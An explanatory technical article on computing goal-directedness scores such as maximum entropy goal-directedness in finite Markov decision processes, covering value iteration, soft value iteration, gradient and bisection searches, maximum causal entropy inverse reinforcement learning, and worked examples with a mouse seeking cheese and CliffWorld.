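# Computing goal-directedness scores in finite Markov decision processes: algorithms and their cost

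## What a goal-directedness score is and what has to be computed

A goal-directedness score measures how well the pursuit of some goal explains what a system does. The system can be an animal, a thermostat, a chess program or a simulated robot. The calculation uses a record of the system's actions or a full description of how it chooses them. The score is high when a goal explains the choices better than chance or a simple reflex would.

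MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, defined one such score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They wanted a measure partly because many concerns about harm from AI are about systems that pursue goals, and partly because pursuing goals is central to what philosophers mean by agency. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed another score, the probability that a system is an agent, which acts to achieve something, rather than a device, which only reacts to its inputs. Both groups tested their scores in small finite Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step in an environment with finitely many situations.

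### Dennett's criterion

Both groups were also guided by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we should ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to work this out from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that the thing will do what its makers built it to do, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent. One works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett counts any system that this last strategy predicts well as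 an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988).

The predictions need not be exact. A typical chess position has many legal moves, of which Dennett reckons perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. If we assume that the opponent wants to win, we often cannot predict the next move, but we can rule out most of the legal ones. A score built on this idea therefore has to give credit for the probabilities assigned to moves, not only for correct guesses.

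Dennett also saw that the criterion could be met trivially. A lectern behaves exactly as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. Attributing this belief and desire to the lectern always correctly predicts that it will stay put, but adds nothing, because the observer already knew that it would and chose the desire to fit.

One objection is that goal-directedness depends on the observer. Dennett's first statement of the idea, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), already defined a thing as an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, and a recent position paper, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Dennett answered in 1981 that people are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it then predicts is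 an objective fact. Computed scores fit this answer, since two people who agree on the environment, the candidate goals and the rival explanation will get the same number, but the behaviour itself does not determine what they should agree on. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their probability subjective.

### A mouse on nine squares

To predict what an agent with a given goal would do, we need a model of its environment. Suppose a mouse is on a three-by-three grid with cheese in the top right corner. The mouse can try to move up, down, left or right. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the mouse stays where it is. A move into a wall also leaves it in place.

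This is a finite Markov decision process (MDP). It has finitely many states (here, the nine squares), finitely many actions (the four moves), and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, so how the mouse reached a square does not affect where it can go next.

A utility function expresses the goal. Suppose the mouse earns a reward of 1 for each time step it begins on the cheese square and 0 for every other step, and its utility is the sum of these rewards over a run of five steps (the horizon). In ordinary planning, an engineer chooses the reward and looks for behaviour that earns high utility. For a goal-directedness score, the reward is a hypothesis about the mouse's goal, and a reward for reaching the bottom left corner would be a rival hypothesis.

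A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. With a finite horizon, these probabilities may also depend on how many steps remain. The expected return of a policy is the total utility it yields on average. If the mouse starts in the bottom left corner and always heads for the cheese, it needs four successful moves and then has one step left to collect a reward, so the policy's expected return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

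### Value iteration

Even for this mouse, there are too many policies to find the best one for a stated utility function by listing them all and comparing their expected returns. A policy picks one of four actions on each of nine squares at each of five time steps, so there are 4⁴⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible policies.

Richard Bellman's value iteration, from the 1950s, avoids the list by working backwards from the end of the run. Let vₙ(s) stand for the best expected return from state s with n steps remaining. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, state the recurrence in a form that, without discounting of later rewards, reads:

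vₙ(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · vₙ₋₁(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Set v₀(s) to 0 for every state, since nothing more can be earned once the run is over.
2. For each state and each action, add the immediate reward to the average of the previous round's values over the possible next states.
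3. Keep the largest of these figures as the state's new value, and record the action that produced it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until n equals the horizon.

With one step left, only the cheese square has any value. With two steps left, a neighbouring square is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. With three left it is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.89, because a mouse that slips gets another try. On this grid the value depends only on the distance to the cheese:

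| Steps left | On the cheese | 1 move away | 2 moves | 3 moves | 4 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.89 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.89 | 1.78 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.89 | 2.78 | 1.68 | 0.66 |

The work per time step is the number of states times the number of actions times the number of possible successors. Any move by the mouse has at most two successors, the square it aims at and the square it is on, so a round takes at most 9 × 4 × 2 = 72 multiplications and the whole calculation at most 360. If every action could lead to every state, a round would take 9 × 4 × 9 = 324. For this general case, *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) gives the running time of one round as O(MN²) for N states and M actions, meaning that it grows no faster than a constant multiple of MN².

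Running time also grows with the number of rounds. A horizon of one million takes a million rounds to work through, even though it can be written in twenty binary digits. Balaji and colleagues proved that, for horizons written in binary, finding the optimal action is EXPTIME-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, so no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in every case. The result matters little for a mouse with five steps, or even five hundred. Problems with no fixed end need a discount factor γ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Littman and colleagues show that the number of rounds for these problems can grow faster than 1/(1 − γ).

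### Scoring a prediction: a coin with bias 0.8

Value iteration computes a prediction from a goal. To compute a score, we also have to measure how well that prediction matches what happened. A coin is a simple example of how to do this.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8, and we compare two models of it: a biased model with the correct probability and a fair model with probability 0.5. The likelihood of a record of tosses under a model is the probability that the model assigns to exactly that record. For eight heads and two tails in a given order, the likelihood is 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067 under the biased model and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 under the fair model, so the record is nearly 7 times as likely under the biased model.

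Such products soon become tiny, so it is easier to add logarithms. The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the likelihood, measured in nats. A difference of one nat corresponds to a factor of e ≈ 2.72 in probability. When 80% of tosses are heads, the biased model averages 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50 nats per toss. The fair model averages ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 nats for any sequence of tosses. Over a hundred tosses with eighty heads, the gap of 0.19 nats per toss adds up to about 19 nats, which means the biased model gives the sequence more than two hundred million times the probability that the fair model does.

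The figure of 0.50 nats, without its minus sign, is the coin's entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is to someone who knows the probabilities. It is 0 for a coin with two heads and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats for a fair coin, which is the maximum for two outcomes. A mouse that chooses among four moves with equal probability has an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats per step.

MacDermott and colleagues use the same numbers in their opening example, where a mouse finds cheese to its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction based on the goal "get the cheese" has an average log probability of −0.50 nats, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69.

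Overconfident predictions score badly on this scale. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.99 averages about −0.93 nats on the 0.8 coin, worse than a model that treats the coin as fair, and a model that gives heads a probability of 1 scores minus infinity once a tail appears. Ordinary value iteration has the same problem as a model of behaviour, because it returns only the best actions and so gives all others zero probability. Orseau and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent take a suboptimal action with some probability ε. MEG uses soft value iteration, which makes better actions more likely but not certain.

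### Planning, searching and comparing

Computing a full score requires three components. A planner takes a candidate goal and predicts how an agent with that goal would behave. An outer procedure runs the planner on the candidate goals and either searches for the one that best predicts the observed behaviour or averages over all of them. A baseline that assumes no goal provides the log-likelihood that the goal-based predictions must exceed.

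MEG searches over goals and uses uniform chance as its baseline. The score in *Agents and Devices* instead averages over goals, and its baseline is a family of reactive rules that choose the next move from the last move and whatever is directly in front of the system. In one of that paper's gridworld runs, the system heads straight for a magenta balloon. Averaging over four goals, one for each balloon on the grid, gives the run a log-likelihood of −11.31 nats, and the reactive rules give it −18.16. The difference of 6.85 nats means the run is roughly 940 times as likely under the goals as under the reactive rules. Experimenters who set the goal themselves can skip the search. For example, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) counts how many of an agent's moves on a grid agree with an optimal policy.

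The outer procedure must limit the goals it considers, because every policy is optimal for some reward function. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, and a reward for taking exactly the system's actions makes any fixed routine look goal-directed, much as a tailored desire does for Dennett's lectern. MEG can exclude the second kind of reward by allowing only goals that concern chosen variables, such as the states of the MDP. The main alternative is to penalise complicated goals.

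Most of the computation goes into planning, because the outer procedure calls the planner repeatedly. If the candidate goals for the mouse were "reach square 1", "reach square 2" and so on up to 9, planning would take up to nine times 360 multiplications. A search over a continuous family of goals calls the planner at every adjustment. After planning, comparing a recorded run with each goal takes little computation. Orseau and colleagues give a running time proportional to the number of goals times the length of the run.

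### Why "polynomial" can still be hopeless

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Exponential running times grow much faster. At N = 100, an algorithm that takes N² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ᴺ steps needs about 10³⁰. Planning in an MDP is efficient by this definition. Littman and colleagues show that linear programming solves any MDP in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of bits needed to write down the probabilities and rewards. They add that the methods with this guarantee are so slow in practice that people rarely use them.

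N, the number of states, can grow very quickly. If the mouse's grid has ten doors, each open or shut, a state has to record the position of every door as well as the mouse's square. That gives 9 × 2¹⁰ = 9,216 states, and thirty doors give more than nine billion. Sutton and Barto note in *Reinforcement Learning* that the number of states often grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them, which Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can therefore still take time exponential in the number of doors.

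Littman and colleagues therefore restrict their efficiency result to "flat" descriptions, which list every state one by one. A description in terms of doors and squares is far shorter than the list. An algorithm that is efficient relative to the shorter description would have to run in time polynomial in the logarithm of the number of states, which is too little time to visit each state once.

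## Scoring a policy against one stated utility function

A goal-directedness score is easiest to compute when the goal is already specified. An experimenter may know which reward engineers used to train a robot, or may want to check how well a particular goal, such as getting the cheese, fits a mouse's behaviour. Known-utility MEG, the version of MEG for this case, requires no search over goals. It still requires a search over levels of competence, because a clumsy agent and a skilled one can pursue the same goal.

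### One prediction for each level of competence

For a given utility function, MacDermott and colleagues consider every expected return u that some policy can attain, from the worst to the best. For each u, they use the most random policy that attains it as the prediction for that level of competence. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes put forward in 1957. Under this principle, when several probability distributions fit what we know, we choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other choice adds an assumption.

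The score is the accuracy of the best of these predictions, measured against chance:

MEG(π) = max over m of E_π [ Σ ( log m(a | s) − log 1/|A| ) ]

Here π is the policy under test, m is one of the maximum entropy policies, and |A| is the number of actions. The sum is over time steps, and E_π is the average over runs of π.

Here, the randomness of a policy means its causal entropy, which is the expected entropy of its actions given the states it visits, summed over time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains why it would be a mistake to use the entropy of the whole run, states included. That entropy also counts the randomness of the environment, so maximising it would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, whether or not the agent prefers risk.

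### Soft value iteration

In an MDP, a small change to value iteration finds the most random policy at a given return. Soft value iteration replaces the maximum over actions with a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated action values. The result is always at least as large as the maximum. For two actions with values 3 and 1, it is log(e³ + e¹) ≈ 3.13. For two actions with value 3 each, it is 3 + log 2 ≈ 3.69, so having more good options raises the value of a state.

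A rationality parameter β sets how much the rewards count. With n steps remaining, the recurrence is:

wₙ(s) = log Σ over actions a of exp[ β · R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · wₙ₋₁(s′) ]

The recurrence starts from w₀(s) = 0. The probability of an action is the exponential of its bracketed term divided by the sum of these exponentials over all actions. These probabilities define the soft-optimal policy for β. MacDermott and colleagues write the recurrence with an extra division by β, which keeps the values in units of utility and gives the same policy.

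Take the mouse on the three-by-three grid, one square away from the cheese with two steps left. With one step left, w₁ is β + log 4 on the cheese square and log 4 everywhere else, since all four moves are then equally good. Moving towards the cheese succeeds with probability 0.9, so its bracket is 0.9β + log 4. The other three moves have log 4 each. The mouse therefore moves towards the cheese with probability e^(0.9β) / (e^(0.9β) + 3):

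| β | Probability of moving towards the cheese |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.9996 |

When β = 0, the rewards have no effect and the policy is uniform. Negative values of β describe a mouse that avoids the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in a finite-horizon MDP, each attainable return has exactly one maximum entropy policy, and that this policy is soft-optimal for some β, which may be plus or minus infinity. We can therefore search over β instead of searching over a set of policies.

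### Algorithm 1

MacDermott and colleagues find the best β by gradient ascent, which means taking repeated small steps uphill. Their Algorithm 1 takes an MDP with its utility function and a policy π, and works as follows:

1. Choose a starting value for β and a learning rate α, which sets the size of the steps.
2. Run soft value iteration at the current β.
3. Turn the soft values into the soft-optimal policy for β.
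4. Compute the gap g, the expected return of π minus the expected return of the soft-optimal policy.
5. Add α · g to β.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until β settles.
7. Return the average log-probability that the soft-optimal policy gives to the actions of π, minus the figure for uniform chance.

β goes up if π earns more utility than the soft-optimal policy, because the current β is too low for how well the agent performs, and goes down if π earns less.

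Step 4 requires a forward pass through time. The open-source Python library imitation, from which MacDermott and colleagues adapted their code, has separate functions for the backward and forward passes. The backward function stores a probability for every combination of time step, state and action. The forward function starts with the probabilities of the starting states and multiplies them, step by step, by the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Summing the results over time gives the visitation counts, the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each count by the state's reward and summing gives the expected return. The return of π never changes, so the program needs to compute it only once. The library's functions have no setting for β, but multiplying all the rewards by β has the same effect.

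### The mouse that gets the cheese four times in five

For the mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, MacDermott and colleagues make the left and the right equally likely places for the cheese. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The expected utility is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. (Their notation labels this level 0.8, which is the probability of getting the cheese.)

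With only one decision, the soft-optimal policy goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). This equals 0.8 when e^(2β) = 4, so β = log 2 ≈ 0.693. Starting from β = 0 with a learning rate of 1, Algorithm 1 approaches this value quickly:

| Round | β | Return of the soft-optimal policy | Gap g | Score at this β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.063 | 0.1899 |
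| 3 | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.020 | 0.1924 |
| 4 | 0.683 | 0.593 | 0.007 | 0.1927 |
| Limit | 0.693 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.1927 |

The final score of 0.19 nats is the one from the coin calculation, because the best prediction is a coin with bias 0.8.

Searching over β also makes the units of utility irrelevant. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese 0, the best β is log 4 instead of log 2, but the policy and the score are the same. MacDermott and colleagues contrast this with fixing β at 1, as one does when plugging a utility function directly into the standard formula for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the inference of a reward function from behaviour. With β fixed at 1, a mouse that always gets the cheese has an average log-probability of −0.13 under the original utilities and −0.018 under doubled ones, so it seems more goal-directed only because the scale has changed.

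### Why there is only one peak

Gradient ascent can get stuck on a minor peak, but here it cannot. The reason is that the log-probabilities collapse into a very simple expression when we add them up. From the recurrence, the log-probability of an action with n steps remaining is:

log m(a | s) = β · R(s, a) + (average of wₙ₋₁ over the next states) − wₙ(s)

Consider a run of two steps. The first action contributes β times the first reward, plus w₁ of the middle state, minus w₂ of the starting state. The second contributes β times the second reward, minus w₁ of the middle state. On average the two w₁ terms cancel. In a longer run every intermediate term cancels in the same way, like the sections of a telescope sliding into one another, and what remains is:

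average log-probability = β · u − F(β)

Here u is the expected return of the policy being tested, and F(β) is the soft value w at the start of the run, averaged over the possible starting states. Gleave and Toyer derive this result for IRL, where β is fixed at 1 and the reward varies.

We can check the formula on the mouse next to the cheese. With two steps left, the policy of always moving towards the cheese has an expected return of 0.9. At β = 1 the soft value of the mouse's square is log(e^0.9 · 4 + 3 · 4) ≈ 3.08, so the formula gives 0.9 − 3.08 = −2.18. The log-probabilities are log 0.45 ≈ −0.80 for the first move and log 0.25 ≈ −1.39 for the second, and their unrounded sum is also about −2.18.

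F is also the largest value of β × return + entropy that any policy can achieve, and the soft-optimal policy is the one that achieves it. For a fixed policy, this quantity is a linear function of β whose slope is the policy's return. F is the maximum of these lines at each β, so it is convex, and its slope at β is the return of the soft-optimal policy for that β.

It follows that β · u − F(β) is concave and has a single peak, possibly at infinity. Its slope, u minus the return of the soft-optimal policy, is the gap g in Algorithm 1. The two returns are equal at the peak.

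### Only the return counts

The formula has a consequence that MacDermott and colleagues do not spell out. Since u is the only thing about the policy that enters it, any two policies with the same expected return get the same score for that utility function. At the peak, β · u − F(β) equals minus the entropy of the soft-optimal policy. For a horizon of T steps, the whole score is therefore:

MEG(π) = T · log |A| − (the largest entropy of any policy with the same return as π)

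The first term is the entropy of uniformly random play. The score measures how much randomness an agent has to give up to do as well as π, not how random π itself is.

Suppose the mouse in the cheese example always goes left. It is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 because it gets the cheese only half the time, as a random mouse would. That seems right, since knowing that the mouse wants cheese would not help anyone predict that it goes left. Now suppose a mouse always gets the cheese when the cheese is on the left but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. This mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time and scores 0.19, the same as a mouse that gets it 80% of the time on each side, so the score ignores a real regularity in the behaviour.

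The score rises as the return moves away from that of random play in either direction. A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 20% of the time has a best β of −log 2 and also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that a very bad performance is as unlikely to be an accident as a very good one. They suggest multiplying the score by −1 for policies that do worse than chance if one prefers to count avoidance as negative. A utility function that the agent cannot influence always gives a score of 0, because every policy gets the same return as the uniform policy. The zero reward, which makes every policy optimal, therefore gives every policy a score of 0.

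The score also depends on which actions the model includes. If the mouse can also stay put, which never gets it the cheese, the score for always getting the cheese rises from log 2 ≈ 0.69 to log 3 ≈ 1.10, although the mouse behaves exactly as before. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* warns that finer or coarser descriptions of the decisions can change the score. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* criticises behavioural measures for this kind of dependence on modelling assumptions.

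A low MEG score can reflect a lack of ability as well as a lack of interest. A mouse with poor eyesight may do its best and still find the cheese only 80% of the time. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities. A value of 1 means full use, 0 means performance no better than random, and negative values mean worse than random. The mouse would score 1 on this scale, but only 0.19 out of a possible 0.69 with MEG. However, this measure requires testing the mouse's eyesight first, whereas MEG needs only the environment, the utility function and the behaviour.

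### Bisection instead of gradient steps

Because the return of the soft-optimal policy never falls as β rises, we can find the right β by bisection. We start with one β whose soft-optimal policy earns less than π and one whose policy earns more. We then try the midpoint, keep the half of the range that contains the right β, and repeat. Each trial takes one backward pass and one forward pass, the same as a round of Algorithm 1. Twenty trials narrow the range from −10 to 10 down to a width of about 0.00002.

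Unlike gradient ascent, bisection has no learning rate to set. The MEG score does not depend on the scale of the utilities, but the gradient steps do. If the cheese is worth +10 and its absence −10, the correct β for the mouse is 0.069. With a learning rate of 1, which worked well before, β goes from 0 to 6 and then repeats the cycle 2, −2, 14, 10, 6 forever. A smaller learning rate fixes this, but the user has to find one. Returns can be much larger than 10. In the imitation tutorial *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 40-step runs on a small grid earn about 325 on average.

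Stopping the search over β early can understate the score but cannot overstate it, because each β gives a valid prediction and the score is the best that any β can give.

### Scores from recorded runs

Often we have only a record of what a system did, not a table of its action probabilities. MacDermott and colleagues say we can then estimate the score by replacing the average over runs of π with the average over the recorded runs. This estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true score as the record grows. They also say it is unbiased, but that is true only if we fix β in advance, because choosing the β that best fits the record pushes the estimate up.

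The bias is largest when the record contains a single choice by the mouse. If the mouse went towards the cheese, β = ∞ predicts this with certainty, and if it went the other way, β = −∞ does. The estimate is therefore always log 2 ≈ 0.69, the highest possible score, even if the mouse chose by tossing a coin. With ten recorded choices, a mouse that tosses a coin gets an average score of about 0.05 instead of 0. The bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of choices, so it matters most for short records and weak scores.

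The terms in the telescoping formula cancel only if the recorded transitions between states occur as often as the environment's probabilities imply. Gleave and Toyer point out that a finite sample may not satisfy this exactly, but that the approximation is reasonable for a large sample. For a short record from a stochastic environment, adding up the log-probabilities of the actions directly is better.

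### Optimal policies

If π is optimal, no soft-optimal policy with a finite β matches its expected utility, so the gap g stays positive and β grows without limit, while the score approaches a finite value. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the score falls short of log 2 by 0.127 at β = 1, by 0.018 at β = 2 and by 0.0025 at β = 3. As β grows, g shrinks at the same rate as the shortfall, so with a learning rate of 1 the shortfall after k rounds is roughly 1/(4k). In practice, one stops when the score barely changes.

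Writing down the limiting policy directly would be quicker. In the appendix to *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues remark that the maximum entropy policy with the highest return "randomises uniformly between maximal value actions", which is true for a single decision but not in general for several.

Suppose an agent makes two moves and has four actions each time. On the first move, actions A and B are equally good and the other two are bad. All four second moves are optimal after A, but only one is optimal after B, so there are five optimal routes. As β grows, the soft value after A exceeds the soft value after B by log 4, because log-sum-exp adds a term for each optimal action. The limiting policy therefore chooses A with probability 4/5 and B with probability 1/5. This makes all five routes equally likely and gives an entropy of log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats. Choosing A and B with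 probability 1/2 each gives at most 1.39 nats, so it doesn't maximize entropy.

A program that used the uniform rule as a shortcut would get the wrong scores. Algorithm 1 avoids this error because it never uses the rule. In this example, the correct score for every optimal policy is 2 log 4 − log 5 ≈ 1.16, but with the uniform rule an agent that always starts with A would score 0.69 and one that always starts with B would score 2.08.

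*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the same distinction in a more general setting, where an agent maximises its return minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy, weighted by the temperature. As the temperature falls to zero in an MDP small enough to store in a table, the optimal policies converge, but their limit differs from the reference policy with its suboptimal actions removed. If the reference policy is uniform, removing those actions leaves a uniform choice among the optimal ones. The paper also introduces "temperature decoupling", a technique whose limit is the reference policy with suboptimal actions removed, so the uniform rule has a use, though not in computing MEG.

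### Results in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithm in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than its chosen move would. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

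One experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to a region of two, three or four squares along the top row and the right-hand column. For each version they took an optimal policy and computed its score for the matching reward function:

| Length of the goal region | Known-utility MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 |
| 2 | 21.4 |
| 3 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 18.9 |

They say the score falls as the task gets easier, because doing well on a reward function is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation when more policies do well on it. The first three figures fit this account, but the fourth is higher than the third. For an optimal policy, the score depends only on how much freedom the agent has while still earning the highest possible return, so policies that do nearly as well don't affect it. A larger goal region can put some goal squares closer to the start and make the quickest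 route to them the only optimal one, which would raise the score. The search may also have stopped at a different distance from the limit in each version.

These scores are hard to interpret without the highest possible score, which is the horizon times log 4 (about 1.39 nats). The paper does not give the horizon, but it must be at least 29. A score of 37.8 requires at least 28 moves that affect the reward, and the last move never does because the reward depends on the square where the agent begins each step. In the library's documentation, the CliffWorld tutorial has a horizon of 40 steps, which would give a ceiling of 55.5 nats. The shorter example in imitation's *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MCE IRL)* has only 8 steps and a ceiling of 11.1 nats, too low for any of the four scores. Even an optimal policy probably would not reach the ceiling because, for example,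 more than one move may keep the agent in the goal corner once it is there.

In the other experiment the agent took a random action with probability ε and an optimal one otherwise:

| ε | Known-utility MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 |

The score falls towards 0 as the behaviour becomes more random, as it should. The slight rise at ε = 0.9 could be numerical error, or it could be real, because a policy that does slightly worse than uniform play also has a positive score. An agent that moves mostly at random but drifts to the right may spend more time on the cliff than one that wanders near the start.

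The drop at the other end of the table is harder to explain. An optimal policy scores 37.8 with a goal of one square, but making one action in ten random lowers the score to 2.4, a loss of 94%. Some sharp loss is normal, because the score changes fastest near the highest return, where β is very large. But the mouse that chooses between left and right would lose only 29% of its score at ε = 0.1, from 0.69 to 0.49. Part of the difference may arise because random moves next to a cliff do more harm than missing a piece of cheese. A search that stopped too early would also give too low a score. MacDermott and colleagues do not comment on the drop, although the partly random policy still scores 26.1 when the algorithm chooses the utility function.

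## Searching a family of utility functions for the best fit

Often nobody knows which utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences, when we have no clear idea in what way. For such cases they define unknown-utility MEG, which takes a whole family of utility functions and keeps the highest score that any member achieves:

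MEG(π, family) = max over U in the family of MEG(π, U)

Some families are small. Suppose we suspect the mouse cares whether it gets the cheese but don't know which outcome it prefers. Shifting or rescaling a utility function doesn't change the score, so we only need to try three cases: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent. If we allow any reward on any square of a grid, there are infinitely many candidates, so we need a search.

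Adding members to a family can never lower the score, because the maximum then runs over more candidates.

### Algorithm 2

Let θ stand for the parameters that pick out one member of the family, U_θ. They might be the rewards of individual squares or the weights of a neural network. Algorithm 2 extends the gradient ascent on β to θ. With two corrections, it works as follows:

1. Choose starting values for θ and β, and a learning rate α.
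2. Run soft value iteration for U_θ and β, and compute the soft-optimal policy.
3. Compute g_β, the expected return of π minus that of the soft-optimal policy, using U_θ for both.
4. Compute g_θ, the average gradient of U_θ with respect to θ over runs of π, minus the same average over runs of the soft-optimal policy.
5. Add α · g_β to β, and add α · β · g_θ to θ.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until a stopping condition holds.
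7. Return the average log-probability that the soft-optimal policy gives to the actions of π, minus the figure for uniform chance.

When θ lists one reward per square, raising a square's reward by 1 adds 1 to the utility of a run for each visit to that square. The square's entry in g_θ is therefore the expected number of visits by π minus the expected number by the soft-optimal policy. When β is positive, the algorithm raises the reward of squares that π visits more often than the soft-optimal policy does, and lowers the reward of squares that π visits less often.

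Both corrections are in step 5. Line 8 of the printed algorithm sets θ to β + α · g_θ, which would replace every parameter with a number near β. This must be a misprint for θ + α · g_θ.

The other correction is to multiply g_θ by β. MacDermott and colleagues give g_θ as the derivative of the predictive accuracy with respect to θ, but the exact derivative is β · g_θ, because U_θ affects the soft-optimal policy only through the product β · U_θ. Leaving out β changes only the length of the steps when β is positive, but it reverses their direction when β is negative, so a small step in θ then makes the prediction worse.

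Dropping β is often simpler. Scaling the rewards has the same effect as changing β, so if the family contains every multiple of each of its members, we can fix β at 1 and let θ set the scale. Then g_θ is the exact derivative. We need a separate β only for families with a fixed scale, such as "a reward of 1 on one square and 0 on the others".

### Matching what the agent does, and nothing else

With β fixed at 1, Algorithm 2 is the standard method of maximum causal entropy IRL. Ziebart introduced the principle behind it in his doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). The main theorems also appear in a conference paper, *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010).

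The method assumes that the utility is a weighted sum of given features, which are quantities that add up over a run. In CliffWorld, the features could be the number of steps on the goal, on the cliff and on other squares. The environment's own reward then has weights of 10, −10 and −1.

A policy with the same average feature counts as π earns the same return as π for every choice of weights, so it does as well as the agent even if we don't know what the agent wants. Usually many policies match these counts, and maximum causal entropy IRL picks the most random of them.

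The method also needs random policies because, as Ziebart and colleagues point out, there is usually no set of weights for which an optimal policy reproduces an imperfect agent's feature counts. They tested this on a simulated helicopter hovering task, using five demonstration flights of 100 time steps in which the controller chose its actions noisily. An earlier method, which looked for a cost function that made the demonstrations optimal, produced a poor controller. The controller based on maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations.

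Ziebart and colleagues also prove a guarantee that suits prediction-based scores. Suppose an adversary may choose any policy with the observed feature counts, and we must predict its actions one at a time. The maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case loss, where the loss is minus the log-probability of the actions taken, and any other prediction relies on information that is not in the feature counts.

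Gleave and Toyer derive the weights from the same calculation. They attach a penalty weight to each mismatch between the two sets of counts and adjust the penalties until the mismatches disappear. These penalties serve as the rewards in soft value iteration.

### One peak when the utility is linear

When the utility is a weighted sum of features, the search has no false peaks. The argument is the one for β, with several weights in place of one number. Let w be the list of weights and f(π) the list of average feature counts of π, and fix β at 1. The telescoping sum then gives:

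average log-probability = w · f(π) − F(w)

F(w) = max over policies m of [ w · f(m) + entropy of m ]

As before, F is convex, so w · f(π) − F(w) is concave in w, and gradient ascent with suitable step sizes approaches its highest value from any starting point.

At the peak, the soft-optimal policy has the same feature counts as π, and no policy with these counts is more random. The score is therefore:

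MEG(π, family) = T · log |A| − (the largest entropy of any policy with the same feature counts as π)

Known-utility MEG has the same form, with the return as its only constraint. Each additional feature adds a constraint, which may rule out more policies, so it can raise the score but not lower it.

MacDermott and colleagues list the restriction to linear utility functions as a limitation of maximum causal entropy IRL. In a finite MDP, linear functions can still represent every utility function that adds up rewards for states. This requires one feature per state, which counts the visits to that state and whose weight is the state's reward. The feature counts are then the visitation counts, and the score is the maximum entropy minus the largest entropy attainable with the same visitation counts.

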